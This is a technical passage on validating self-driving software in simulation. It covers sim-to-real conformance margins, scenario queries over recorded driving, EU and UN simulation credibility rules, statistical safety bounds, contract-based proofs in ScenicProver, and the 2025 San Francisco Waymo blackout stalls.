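The last cause is Apollo's non-determinism. Five repeated simulations with identical settings produced paths that were 1.1 to 3.7 apart in Skorokhod distance. Because the simulator is deterministic, the variation must have come from Apollo or from the way it exchanges data with the simulator. In two of the four cases, the variation was more than half as large as the gap between simulation and reality, so even a perfect simulator would not have reproduced the real path exactly. A single simulated run is also not enough to establish whether a test is safe. F1 had failed by only 27 centimetres, and a repeat might have passed. Fremont and colleagues suggest preferring tests whose simulated results vary little, because these are more likely to be reproducible on the track. Widely varying results may also be a sign that the software is too sensitive.

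### What a bound on the gap would guarantee

Testers could transfer a safety result from the simulator to the road if they knew a bound on the gap between simulated and real runs. The simulator *conforms* to reality within ε if every real run has a simulated run of the same test at a distance of at most ε. In *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) prove that if two traces are close in Skorokhod distance and one satisfies a formula of timed temporal logic, the other satisfies a slightly relaxed version of it. To guarantee the original property on the road, a tester therefore has to prove a stricter one in simulation.

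The GoMentum rule shows how much stricter. Let D_sim be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian in any simulated run, and let v be the pedestrian's speed. Suppose the pedestrian moves identically in both worlds and only the car's path differs. Take any moment of the real run. By conformance, there is a simulated moment, at most ε seconds earlier or later, when the simulated car was within ε metres of the real car's position. Between those two moments the pedestrian walked at most vε metres. The real distance can therefore be smaller than the simulated one by at most those two amounts:

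D_real ≥ D_sim − ε − vε.

At a walking speed of 1 m/s, the safety margin is 2ε. If ε were 0.5, the car would have to stay at least 3.5 metres from the pedestrian in every simulated run, instead of 2.5, to guarantee that the rule holds on the road. The required distance would be at least 12.6 metres if ε were 5.05, the smallest gap measured at GoMentum, and 24.3 metres if it were 10.88, the largest. None of the seven chosen tests had a simulated distance above 5.95 metres.

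5.95 metres would be enough only if ε were below about 1.7. In three of the four cases, the repeated simulations differed by more than that, so the unpredictability of the driving software alone would have used up the whole margin, even if the simulator had no error.

A rule with a deadline needs a margin in time as well as distance. To guarantee that the real car clears a junction within 20 seconds, the simulated car would have to clear it by ε metres within 20 − ε seconds. Simulated failures need a margin too. If every simulated run also has a real run within ε, a simulated failure proves a real one only when the simulated distance is below 2.5 − 2ε metres. The simulated distance in F2 is 1.91 metres, so F2 would prove a real failure only if ε were below 0.295.

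Much of this margin comes from comparing whole paths when the rule concerns only one distance. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) discusses a task-specific kind of conformance, under which two systems can match even if their paths are completely different. For GoMentum, this would mean comparing only the closest approaches. In 17 of the 23 track runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated car had, so the simulator usually underestimated the distance. Its largest overestimate was in M3, where the real car came 3.9 metres closer. Allowing for an error of that size would require a simulated distance of 6.4 metres, which is about half of 12.6 but still more than any of the seven tests achieved.

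The largest error in a handful of runs also does not bound the error in all runs. If the error stays within some ε in all of 59 independent track runs, a tester can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 95% of such runs. Having the same confidence about 99% of runs requires 299 runs. At GoMentum's pace, those would take eight people about six days, and the result would apply only to one pedestrian at one junction.

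### Looking for the failure in recorded driving

Recorded driving can replace some of this track work. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a Scenic program as a search query. The tester describes a simulated failure as a program, searches a collection of real recordings for matching scenes, and runs the car's software on the sensor data from those scenes. If the software fails there too, the failure was not just a product of artificial images. This method handled single scenes, and *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to scenes that change over time.

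The search uses labels that people or software have added to each frame, not the images themselves. The labels include the type and position of every road user, its lane, and what it is doing ("following lane", "changing lane", "stationary"). A recording matches a Scenic program if the program could generate its first scene and if, at every later step, each road user does something the program allows in that situation. The search ignores probabilities and treats the program as a set of permitted runs, much as OpenSCENARIO DSL treats its models.

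In Kim and colleagues' example, a car follows its lane and changes lane when a stationary car is closer than `Range(1, 15)` metres. In a recording of two cars, the distance between them is 20, 14, 10, 6 and then 1.4 metres. At 20 metres, the program allows only lane following. From 14 metres down, it allows either lane following or a lane change, because the randomly drawn threshold could be above or below the actual distance. The moving car follows its lane for two steps, changes lane for two steps and then follows its lane again, so the recording matches the program. It would not match if the car had begun changing lane at 20 metres.

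The algorithm also has to match each recorded car to a role in the program. It first tries the stationary car as the ego, but the program doesn't allow a stationary ego, so it swaps the two cars. This search becomes slow with many road users. A program with eight cars has 8! = 40,320 possible assignments, and in the experiments such searches exceeded the 10-second limit. By contrast, search time grew only in proportion to the length of the recording.

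Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a match exactly when the labels contain one, but the labels may be wrong. In a test on 20 videos from the nuScenes dataset, five for each of four scenarios, the algorithm judged 80% correctly. GPT-4o judged 60% correctly and Claude 3.5 judged 45%, but newer models have replaced both, and the lead over GPT-4o is only four videos. The algorithm's errors came from the software that labelled the cars' behaviour. In one recording, for example, the software changed a left-turning car's label to a right turn partway through.

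Kim and colleagues tested only the search. They did not take a failure from simulation, find matching scenes in the recordings and run the failing software on them, so they have not yet shown how many simulated failures would also occur on recorded data.

A program that matches a failure may also match many safe recordings. About 98% of the GoMentum program's runs were safe, so a recording that matched the program would probably be safe. A tester would first have to narrow the program's ranges to the values that caused failures.

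The algorithm also supports only part of Scenic. It excludes variables inside behaviours and requires a road user's actions to depend only on the current scene. It would not support the earlier pedestrian program, which draws a walking pace once and keeps it. The GoMentum pedestrian would probably need rewriting too, because when it moves on depends on how long it has already hesitated.

The third limitation is that a recording is an open-loop test, so the recorded scene doesn't change in response to the car. It can show whether Apollo detects a real pedestrian in the situation where it missed the dummy, or predicts the pedestrian's path correctly, but not what happens after the car inches forward. The planner caused four of the six unsafe runs at GoMentum, and the track remains the better test for failures like these. If the search finds no match, the dataset does not contain the scenario,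 and the tester learns nothing about the failure.

Researchers can also use recordings to check the simulated traffic instead of the car. For example, the 2026 comparison by Mühlenstädt and Bause found too few cut-outs in CARLA. Such a comparison doesn't involve the sensors or software of the car under test, so the traffic could match perfectly while the car still behaved differently in simulation.

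### What regulators require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the EU. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that its virtual toolchain (the simulator and the models and tools used with it) is credible. The regulation sets no numerical accuracy threshold, so the manufacturer chooses the measures and the tolerance between simulated and real results, and must justify that this tolerance is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

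The measures may include positions and speeds over time, detection rates, the moment of braking or the time to collision. The manufacturer must list the scenarios in which it compared the toolchain with reality, along with the limits of their parameters. The scenarios should cover as much as possible of the design domain in which the manufacturer uses simulation. The manufacturer must also document the code checks, estimate numerical errors, and identify the parameters that affect the results most.

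The regulation treats uncertainty much as the conformance calculation does. The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model parameters and the model structure, and how it affects the results. Depending on how large the uncertainty is, the manufacturer must then add safety margins when it uses simulated results. For instance, if simulated distances to pedestrians can be 2 metres too large, a simulated clearance of 3 metres is weak evidence for a rule that requires 2.5 metres. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose how to calculate the margin.

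Random models must be able to repeat any run exactly, and the manufacturer must report how much their results vary. The GoMentum simulator could repeat its own part of a run exactly, but the driving software, Apollo, could not. A manufacturer might argue that its driving software is the system under test, not one of the models. If so, this requirement would not cover the kind of variation that mattered most in the repeated simulations.

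All this evidence goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must keep up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out its own physical tests. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on the assessment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, adds detailed rules for automated valet parking and leaves the credibility requirements unchanged.

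The UN regulation on driver assistance systems, in which a human driver remains responsible, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. The UN's vehicle standards forum then approved a common framework for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

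The new UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but the formal procedure takes longer.

The forum also prepared a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft's approach as safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. The forum's session records, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), confirm that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail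 tests.

Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft requires manufacturers to document the scope, assumptions, limitations and numerical errors of their toolchains, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft requires quality in proportion to the risk but does not prescribe a level of fidelity. London's company sells simulators and benefits from such rules, though his description closely resembles the EU's requirements. He suspects that regulators avoided a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how it is configured, which makes toolchains very hard to compare. An ASAM group that includes rFpro is working on standard measures of simulation quality.

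## What guarantees can be derived from a scenario model

With a trusted simulator, the simplest guarantee that a finite number of simulations can support is a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe. To get this bound, the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and draws them independently from the program's distribution. An OpenSCENARIO DSL model alone doesn't support such a bound because it has no distribution to draw from.

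### A lower bound from independent runs

Let p be the unknown probability that a run is safe. Then n independent runs are all safe with probability pⁿ. If all n runs turn out safe, the tester can rule out, with confidence c, every value of p for which pⁿ is below 1 − c. This leaves

p ≥ (1 − c)^(1/n).

For 1,000 safe runs at 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on the probability of a safe run is 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9931. The car could still fail as often as once in every 145 runs. Lowering that to one in 10,000 would take about 69,000 safe runs, or 80 days on one machine at 100 seconds per simulation. The 99.9% confidence means that if many testers used this method, at least 99.9% of them would get a correct bound.

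The formula is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). If some runs fail, the bound is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one has probability 1 − c. With 10 failures in 1,000 runs, 99% of the runs are safe, but the bound is only about 97.6%.

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found that many verification tools use intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. The textbook interval has a width proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the observed share of safe runs. After ten safe runs and no failures, the width is zero and the tool reports a safety of exactly 100%. Another common method, the Okamoto bound, is correct but gives wider intervals than necessary. For the 1,000 safe runs above, its lower bound on safety would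 be only 94.1%. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. They also warn against recalculating the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the stated confidence then no longer holds.

Falsification gives no bound of this kind, because a search chooses each run based on earlier ones. Suppose 5% of the program's distribution leads to a collision, but the search has settled on a different part. It could make 1,000 runs without a collision, whereas 1,000 independent runs would almost certainly include one. Searches do tend to settle in this way. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they often converge on a single failure.

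According to *Part-X*, falsification is not used in certification because it gives no guarantee when the test budget runs out. The paper's search algorithm, also called Part-X, therefore also estimates the probability that failures exist and identifies the regions where they may lie. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. Only the second criterion limits how often the system fails.

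### Contracts for the parts of a system

A bound from whole-system tests does not use what engineers already know about the parts. The manufacturer may know when the radar is accurate, and someone may have proved that the braking logic is correct. *ScenicProver*, published in November 2025 and revised a year later, combines such knowledge with tests.

The user divides the ego into components with named inputs and outputs. A component can be readable code or a black box such as a neural network. Each component has one or more contracts, each made up of an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) traces the idea to an older technique for verifying hardware and software, and extends it to systems with random behaviour.

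In *ScenicProver*, both parts of a contract are formulas in temporal logic that may contain any Scenic expression. Slightly simplified, the guarantee for an emergency brake's safety filter is:

```
always ((next dist) <= buffer + 0.1) implies ((next throttle) == -1)
```

Whenever the measured distance is at most the buffer plus 10 centimetres, the filter must command full braking. A trace satisfies a contract if its guarantee G holds or its assumption A fails (A ⇒ G).

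The tool accepts three kinds of evidence that a component satisfies its contract. Tests on scenes from a Scenic program give a Clopper–Pearson bound. A proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, gives 100%, though for now the tool can translate only simple code without loops into Lean. For an assumption, the third kind, the user enters a probability and a confidence, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet, and the tool takes them as given. The tool then prints an assurance case, a tree that traces the final percentage back to the tests, proofs and assumptions behind it.

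### Rules for combining evidence

*Refinement* replaces a contract with a weaker one and keeps the bound. If tests show that a sensor is accurate to within 10 centimetres in all weather in at least 97% of runs, then at least 97% of runs also satisfy the weaker contract that the sensor is accurate to within 50 centimetres in dry weather. Wet runs satisfy this weaker contract automatically.

*Composition* joins the contracts of different components. If they hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

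p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If perception works in at least 95% of runs and the brakes work in at least 99%, both work in at least 94%, because their failure rates add up to at most 6%. With failure rates of exactly 5% and 1%, both work in 94% of runs if the failures never coincide, 94.05% if they are independent, and 95% if the brakes fail only when perception does. The bound therefore holds even if rain affects both components at once. It weakens as components are added, and is only 80% for 20 components at 99% each.

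The rule also multiplies the confidences, which requires independent evidence for the two bounds. At 99.9% each, the combined confidence is 99.8%. Independence makes little difference here, because adding the two chances of error doesn't require it and also gives 99.8%. It matters more that both bounds refer to the same distribution of runs. If a manufacturer tested the brakes only on dry roads, its 99% figure can't be combined with a perception result from a program in which it often rains.

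*Weak merge*, which the developers introduced, joins two contracts for the same component under different conditions. If the first assumption holds with probability P(A₁), the bound is

p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁)),

where p₂ refers to the runs in which A₁ is false. Suppose a proof covers fair weather, which makes up 35% of runs, and tests in all other weather give 90%. The result is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.90 = 93.5%.

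The tool checks from the starting scene whether the proof applies to a run. If it does, the tool counts the run as a success without simulating it, which leaves more time to simulate other runs. This works if the weather stays the same throughout a run, but not if rain may begin halfway.

Under the merged contract, only one of the two guarantees has to hold. If the fair-weather contract limited the error to 10 centimetres and the other limited it to a metre, an error of a metre on a sunny day would satisfy the merged contract. In both of the developers' case studies the two guarantees match, so merging the contracts does not weaken the guarantee.

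### An emergency brake with three distance sensors

In the first case study, a car follows another and must always stay more than 5 metres behind it. Three simulated sensors measure the distance, each with its own error model:

| Sensor | Simulated error | Condition in which the contract promises accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sometimes reads too high, more often behind a narrow car | The car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide |
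| Laser | Sometimes reads too low in conditions such as rain and snow | Fair weather |
| Camera | Small, normally distributed noise | None |

The car uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 10 centimetres of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 20.05, 19.95 and 12, the median is 19.95. This argument covers wide cars in fair weather, about 35% of the program's distribution, so the tool needs to simulate only the other 65%.

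The safety filter overrides the car's normal throttle controller, so nobody has to verify that controller. The developers proved in Lean that the filter brakes when it should. They assumed that the speedometer is exact, and that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99% of runs. A final Lean proof derives the 5-metre rule from these contracts.

After eight hours of testing, the tool guaranteed the rule with a probability of 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. A baseline without the sensor contracts reached 91.55%. The developers describe the baseline as testing the whole system, but its assurance case shows that they tested only perception and then subtracted a percentage point for the brakes:

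92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%.

A test of the whole car would have counted how often it stayed more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. That might have given a higher figure, because a distance error of 11 centimetres violates the perception contract but will rarely cause a dangerous approach. The case study therefore doesn't show how much contracts improve on true whole-system testing.

| Case study | Simulated runs | Runs counted without simulation | Failures | Guaranteed probability |
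|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake, baseline | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Emergency brake, with sensor contracts | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, baseline | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with contracts | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% |

The counts for the emergency brake are hard to reconcile. Both methods estimate how often the measured distance stays within 10 centimetres of the truth, but the estimate was 93.9% in the baseline and 96.4% with the contracts. This difference is far too large to be chance, and it accounts for most of the gain of three percentage points. Skipping runs that are certain to succeed should only reduce the uncertainty of the estimate.

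The simulated sensors may sometimes err behind wide cars in fair weather, although the assumed contracts rule this out. To explain the difference, they would have to err in about 7.5% of such runs, and the bound for perception would then be too high even in simulation. The two test series may also have differed in some other way. Simulating a few hundred of the skipped runs would probably show which explanation is correct.

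### A drone near a wall and the ground

In the second case study, an inspection drone must stay more than a metre from a wall and from the floor of its permitted corridor. It must also keep making progress while it is still far away, so it can't satisfy the contract by hovering. The drone estimates its position by satellite and, separately, from its camera and motion sensors, then uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle.

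A speed limiter caps the drone's speed towards the wall at m − 3.2 metres per second, where m is the estimated distance in metres, or at 2 m/s if that is lower. At 4 metres the drone may approach at 0.8 m/s, and at 3.2 metres it must stop approaching. With good satellite reception and moderate wind, the contracts assume position errors of at most 30 centimetres, and a Lean proof shows that the drone is then safe. This combination of reception and wind makes up about 53% of the program's distribution.

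The drone had no failures in either test series, so both results follow from the formula for safe runs. In eight hours, the baseline simulated 1,752 flights of the complete drone, which gives 0.001^(1/1,752) ≈ 99.61%. With the contracts, the tool simulated almost as many flights, all outside the rated conditions, and counted another 1,980 as safe because of the proof. This gives 99.81%, which the baseline would have needed about 17 hours to reach.

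The lack of failures outside the rated conditions is not very surprising, because the largest satellite error in the model is 1.5 metres. A drone that stops at an estimated 3.2 metres is therefore still at least 1.7 metres away.

The developers wrote the Lean proofs for the emergency brake by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the AI's proofs, because *ScenicProver* generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs. Lean can't check whether the contracts match what the engineers meant.

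### What the percentages refer to

The 35% and 53% are probabilities under the developers' own programs, not measured exposures. Suppose the program had more snow and narrow cars, so that the sensor contracts covered only 10% of runs. The tests outside the covered conditions gave a bound of 93.34% for perception, so the weak merge formula would give

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9334 ≈ 94.0%,

and about 93% after subtracting a point for the brakes. If the contracts covered 70% of runs, the same calculation would give about 97%, although the sensors, software and brakes would be identical.

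Scenic also discarded 559 of the 4,153 baseline runs for the emergency brake, or about 13%, and the bound covers only the rest. If the ego car's driving influenced which runs Scenic discarded, the result is biased in the same way as when the ego can affect whether a requirement is met.

A contract also holds whenever its assumption fails, however badly the car behaves. The emergency brake's contract assumes that the car starts from rest with a sufficient gap, that neither car loses more than 0.9 metres per time step of speed in one step, and that the gap changes only through their relative speed. If another car cuts in, the gap to the car ahead shrinks suddenly. This violates the last assumption, so the contract counts the run as satisfied even if the cars collide. To find out how often the car is really safe, the tester also needs the probability that the assumptions hold:

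P(G) ≥ P(A ⇒ G) + P(A) − 1.

If the assumptions hold in 90% of runs, a contract probability of 94.59% guarantees safe behaviour in only 84.59% of all runs. A contract with an impossible assumption holds in 100% of runs but doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in any of them.

The sensor contracts are assumptions too. If the radar were wrong behind 2% of wide cars, the tool would still count all those runs as successes, and further testing outside the contract's conditions would never reveal the error. The developers say their bounds apply to the simulated system, and they leave the difference between the simulated and real systems to future work.

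### Measuring sensor errors in each condition

Engineers can measure a sensor's errors instead of assuming them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for TaxiNet, Boeing's aircraft-taxiing network. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

For each lighting condition, a table lists the probability of every estimate given the aircraft's true position and heading. Together with a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, the table defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program can then calculate, without sampling any runs, the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

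In these results, the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%, and then taxis for two phases of 20 steps each:

| Lighting in the two phases | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Both conditions pooled in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled table overstates the danger tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark. It has the same flaw as a Scenic program that draws the sensor error independently of the weather.

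Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for phases in any order. Let φ be a condition on the distribution of the aircraft's state. Suppose every kind of phase that starts under φ leads to an error with probability at most ε, and that the runs without an error satisfy φ again at the end. Then k phases lead to an error with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 1% and 20 phases, the bound is 18.2% for any order of light and dark phases. φ serves as a contract between consecutive phases.

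The calculation is exact for the model, but the model treats the measured frequencies as true probabilities, without accounting for the limited number of images. It also draws a new perception error at every step. In reality, a shadow can push the estimate in the same direction for many steps, which takes an aircraft further off course than errors that partly cancel out.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, combine Scenic scenarios in sequence without such a model. They simulate a straight road, a junction, a roundabout and a curve separately, then estimate results for routes made of several pieces. A car usually enters a junction in a different state after a straight road than in a separate test, so they use importance weighting to adjust for the state in which the previous piece ended. They can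 reuse the same runs for many routes, which saves simulation time.

Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method with direct simulation for seven routes and four specifications. Most estimates were close, but the largest error was 11.6 percentage points (42.6% instead of 31.0%). It arose because the states in which one piece ended overlapped too little with the states from which the separate tests of the next piece had started. For the two safety specifications on fixed routes, the combined estimate was higher than the direct one in nine of ten cases, by up to 7.8 points, so the method tended to make the car look safer than it was. They present their results as estimates, and without a limit on the error where pieces join, these can't serve as lower bounds.

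### Which interaction failures a contract proof can catch

Contract proofs are good for finding components that work as specified but don't fit together. Suppose the emergency brake's designer had left the 0.1 out of the safety filter. The sensors could still meet their contract with a reading 10 centimetres too high, and the filter would brake whenever the measured distance reached the buffer, but the car would start braking up to 10 centimetres too late. Engineers call this an emergent hazard because it arises from the interaction of parts that each meet their own specification. Here, the proof of the 5-metre rule should fail at the step that joins perception to braking, even if no test has ever produced the dangerous combination.

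Tests of the complete system can detect harmful interactions with other road users, provided that the Scenic program generates them and the contract forbids their outcome. The drone was tested as a complete system outside its rated conditions, though with wind and poor reception instead of other agents. The emergency brake's tests checked only the distance measurement, so they would miss a later failure arising from another driver's response to the car's braking.

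A proof can also miss an interaction between components if the contracts leave it out. For example, hard braking tilts a car forward and might point the radar at the road. The radar's contract states that the radar is accurate behind every wide car, so the proof would still succeed. A simulation would show the problem only if its sensor model included the tilt, but the model in the case study adds errors directly to the true distance.

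The emergency brake's contract also doesn't cover the traffic behind. In snow, the laser may underestimate the distance to the car ahead, and if the camera or radar does too, the car may brake hard for no reason. Braking increases that distance and satisfies the 5-metre rule, but a driver close behind might hit the braking car. To catch that failure, an engineer would have to add a following car to the program and a rule against unnecessary braking to the contract.

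## How far written scenarios can represent open-world interactions

Adding the missing car behind the ego to the emergency-brake program takes a few lines of Scenic. Other missing interactions are harder to add, and the right fix depends on why they are missing.

### Three ways to miss an interaction

A model can include an interaction but make it too rare. Suppose an engineer adds a following car that drives dangerously close in 0.1% of the program's runs but in 2% of real drives (both numbers are invented). A series of 1,000 runs would contain one such car on average, and 37% of such series would contain none. If the runs already include enough close followers, the tester can reweight the results, giving each of these runs 20 times the weight, without simulating anything new. If there are too few, the tester has to raise their probability in the program and run it again.

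The original program gave a close follower zero probability, so reweighting can't introduce one. Scenic could have expressed one, but nobody thought to include it. The idea has to come from outside the program, for example from crash records, where rear-end collisions are common, or from mining recorded traffic for events that match no existing scenario. A search can also find interactions the author did not foresee, but only among what the program contains. VerifAI could vary every speed and gap in the emergency-brake program without ever putting a car behind the ego. To find more unforeseen interactions, a tester needs a broader program, such as one that places several cars anywhere around the ego.

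Other interactions cannot be written with the actors, actions and state variables available. Suppose a police officer stands in a junction and waves cars through. If the simulator's pedestrians can only walk and stand, a program can place the officer there, but "stop" and "go" would look the same in the ego's camera images. The language would need a new action for the gesture and a variable for the driver it addresses. According to Fremont and colleagues, connecting Scenic to a new simulator takes a small library of object types and a layer that translates scenes into the simulator's format. Somebody must also animate a convincing wave and work out how drivers respond to it, which may be harder than extending the language.

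Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, distinguishes uncertainty about the values of environment parameters, about how known variables change over time, and about which agents and variables exist. Seshia considers parameter values manageable, because engineers can estimate them from data, and regards unknown dynamics and unknown variables as much harder. Unknown dynamics remain a problem even when a scenario program includes every relevant road user, because the program may model their behaviour as responding to the wrong things.

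### Reacting, anticipating and adapting

Suppose two cars approach each other on a street where parked vans leave room for only one. A scripted driver might stop when the oncoming car is within 20 metres and otherwise drive on. A human driver also considers what the other driver is about to do. The following invented delays show why this matters:

| | The other driver gives way | The other driver goes |
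|---|---|---|
| This driver goes | 0 s | 20 s (they meet in the gap and one reverses) |
| This driver gives way | 10 s (both wait) | 5 s |

Let q be this driver's estimate of the chance that the other gives way. Going is quicker on average if

20(1 − q) < 10q + 5(1 − q), which means q > 0.6.

Suppose the driver starts with q = 0.5, and that drivers who intend to give way slow down early in 80% of cases, compared with 20% of drivers who intend to go. If the oncoming car slows down early, Bayes' rule raises q to

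0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

so this driver goes. If it doesn't slow down, q falls to 0.2 and this driver waits. The distance between the cars may be the same in both cases, so a behaviour that depends only on distance can't tell them apart.

Much of this can still be coded, because a Scenic behaviour can keep a memory and call ordinary Python functions:

```
behavior MeetAtGap():
    q = 0.5                          # chance that the ego gives way
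    while not past_gap(self):
        if new_signal(ego):          # the ego slows down or speeds up
            q = revise(q, ego)       # Bayes' rule, as above
        if q > 0.6:
            take SetThrottleAction(0.3), SetBrakeAction(0)
        else:
            take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(0.5)
```

The author has to write the three functions `past_gap`, `new_signal` and `revise`. Without the `new_signal` line, the agent would revise its estimate at every time step, and half a second of gentle braking by the ego would count as five independent pieces of evidence, raising q from 0.5 to 0.999. The agent also needs a rule for going after it has waited too long, like GeoScenario2's rule for a four-way stop. Otherwise, two cars that yield to each other could wait forever.

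This agent reads the ego's signals but doesn't plan its own. A driver who edges forward to make the other stop is predicting how the other will respond, so an agent that does this deliberately needs a model of the ego. The traffic orchestrator of Rong and colleagues has a simple version of such a model, in which constraints that the solver adds on the ego's future motion serve as a prediction. However, the solver uses this prediction to bring about the encounter the tester described, whereas a real driver wants to get through the gap. The orchestrator's vehicles also can't move sideways off their fixed paths, so none can pull in between two parked vans to let the ego pass.

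Getting the numbers is harder than writing the code. The 80%, the 20% and the delays all have to come from observing real negotiations, and they probably differ between cities.

Drivers' responses may also change as people get used to automated cars. Suppose a driver starts with an expectation equivalent to having seen automated cars give way in five of ten encounters, and goes first whenever the estimated probability that the car will give way exceeds 0.6. If every automated car the driver then meets gives way, the estimate after n encounters is (5 + n)/(10 + n). It passes 0.6 after the third encounter, and the driver always goes first from then on. A Scenic run lasts perhaps 30 seconds, and the driver's estimate does not carry over to the next run.

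An author could draw q from a distribution measured in a particular month, but it would depend on how automated cars had driven until then. If a new software version drives more assertively, other drivers will gradually change their expectations, and a test against today's drivers may describe only the first weeks after the release. The author could also simulate a series of encounters and carry the driver's estimate from one to the next. Each series would then count as a single run in the statistical bounds, because its encounters depend on each other. Simulating a thousand series of 50 encounters, at 100 seconds per encounter, would take 58 days on one machine, and the author would still have to guess how the driver learns.

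### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. In some cases, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

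According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars remained at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars logged 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Congestion and other drivers caused some of these stops, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

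SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits the filing, since 4% of 1,593 is 64. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative described such obstructions in January as a "small number of instances". KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

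A small queue model shows how cars that each follow their rules can block a city together. Let N be the number of cars in the area, W the number waiting for an answer, r the number of requests per minute from each car that is still driving, and m the number of requests that the remote staff can answer per minute. The queue stops growing when new requests match answers:

(N − W) × r = m, so W = N − m/r.

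If the result is negative, the staff can keep up and there is hardly any queue. Waymo declined to give the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, so this example uses invented numbers: 400 cars and five workers who each answer two requests a minute. If each car needs confirmation once an hour, about 6.7 requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer 10. If each car needs it every half hour, W rises to 100, so a quarter of the fleet is standing still, and each waiting car waits ten minutes. With 40 cars, the same five workers would easily keep up in both cases. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

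A Scenic program with one Waymo car and one dark traffic light would not show the problem. Its author might draw the delay before the remote answer from `Range(5, 15)` seconds, and the car would pass every run. That range is realistic only while the staff can keep up, which depends on all the other cars. A tester also can't get a useful guarantee for the fleet by combining single-car results. If each of 829 cars behaved correctly with a probability of at least 99.9%, the rule for combining contracts would guarantee only a 17.1% chance that all of them did.

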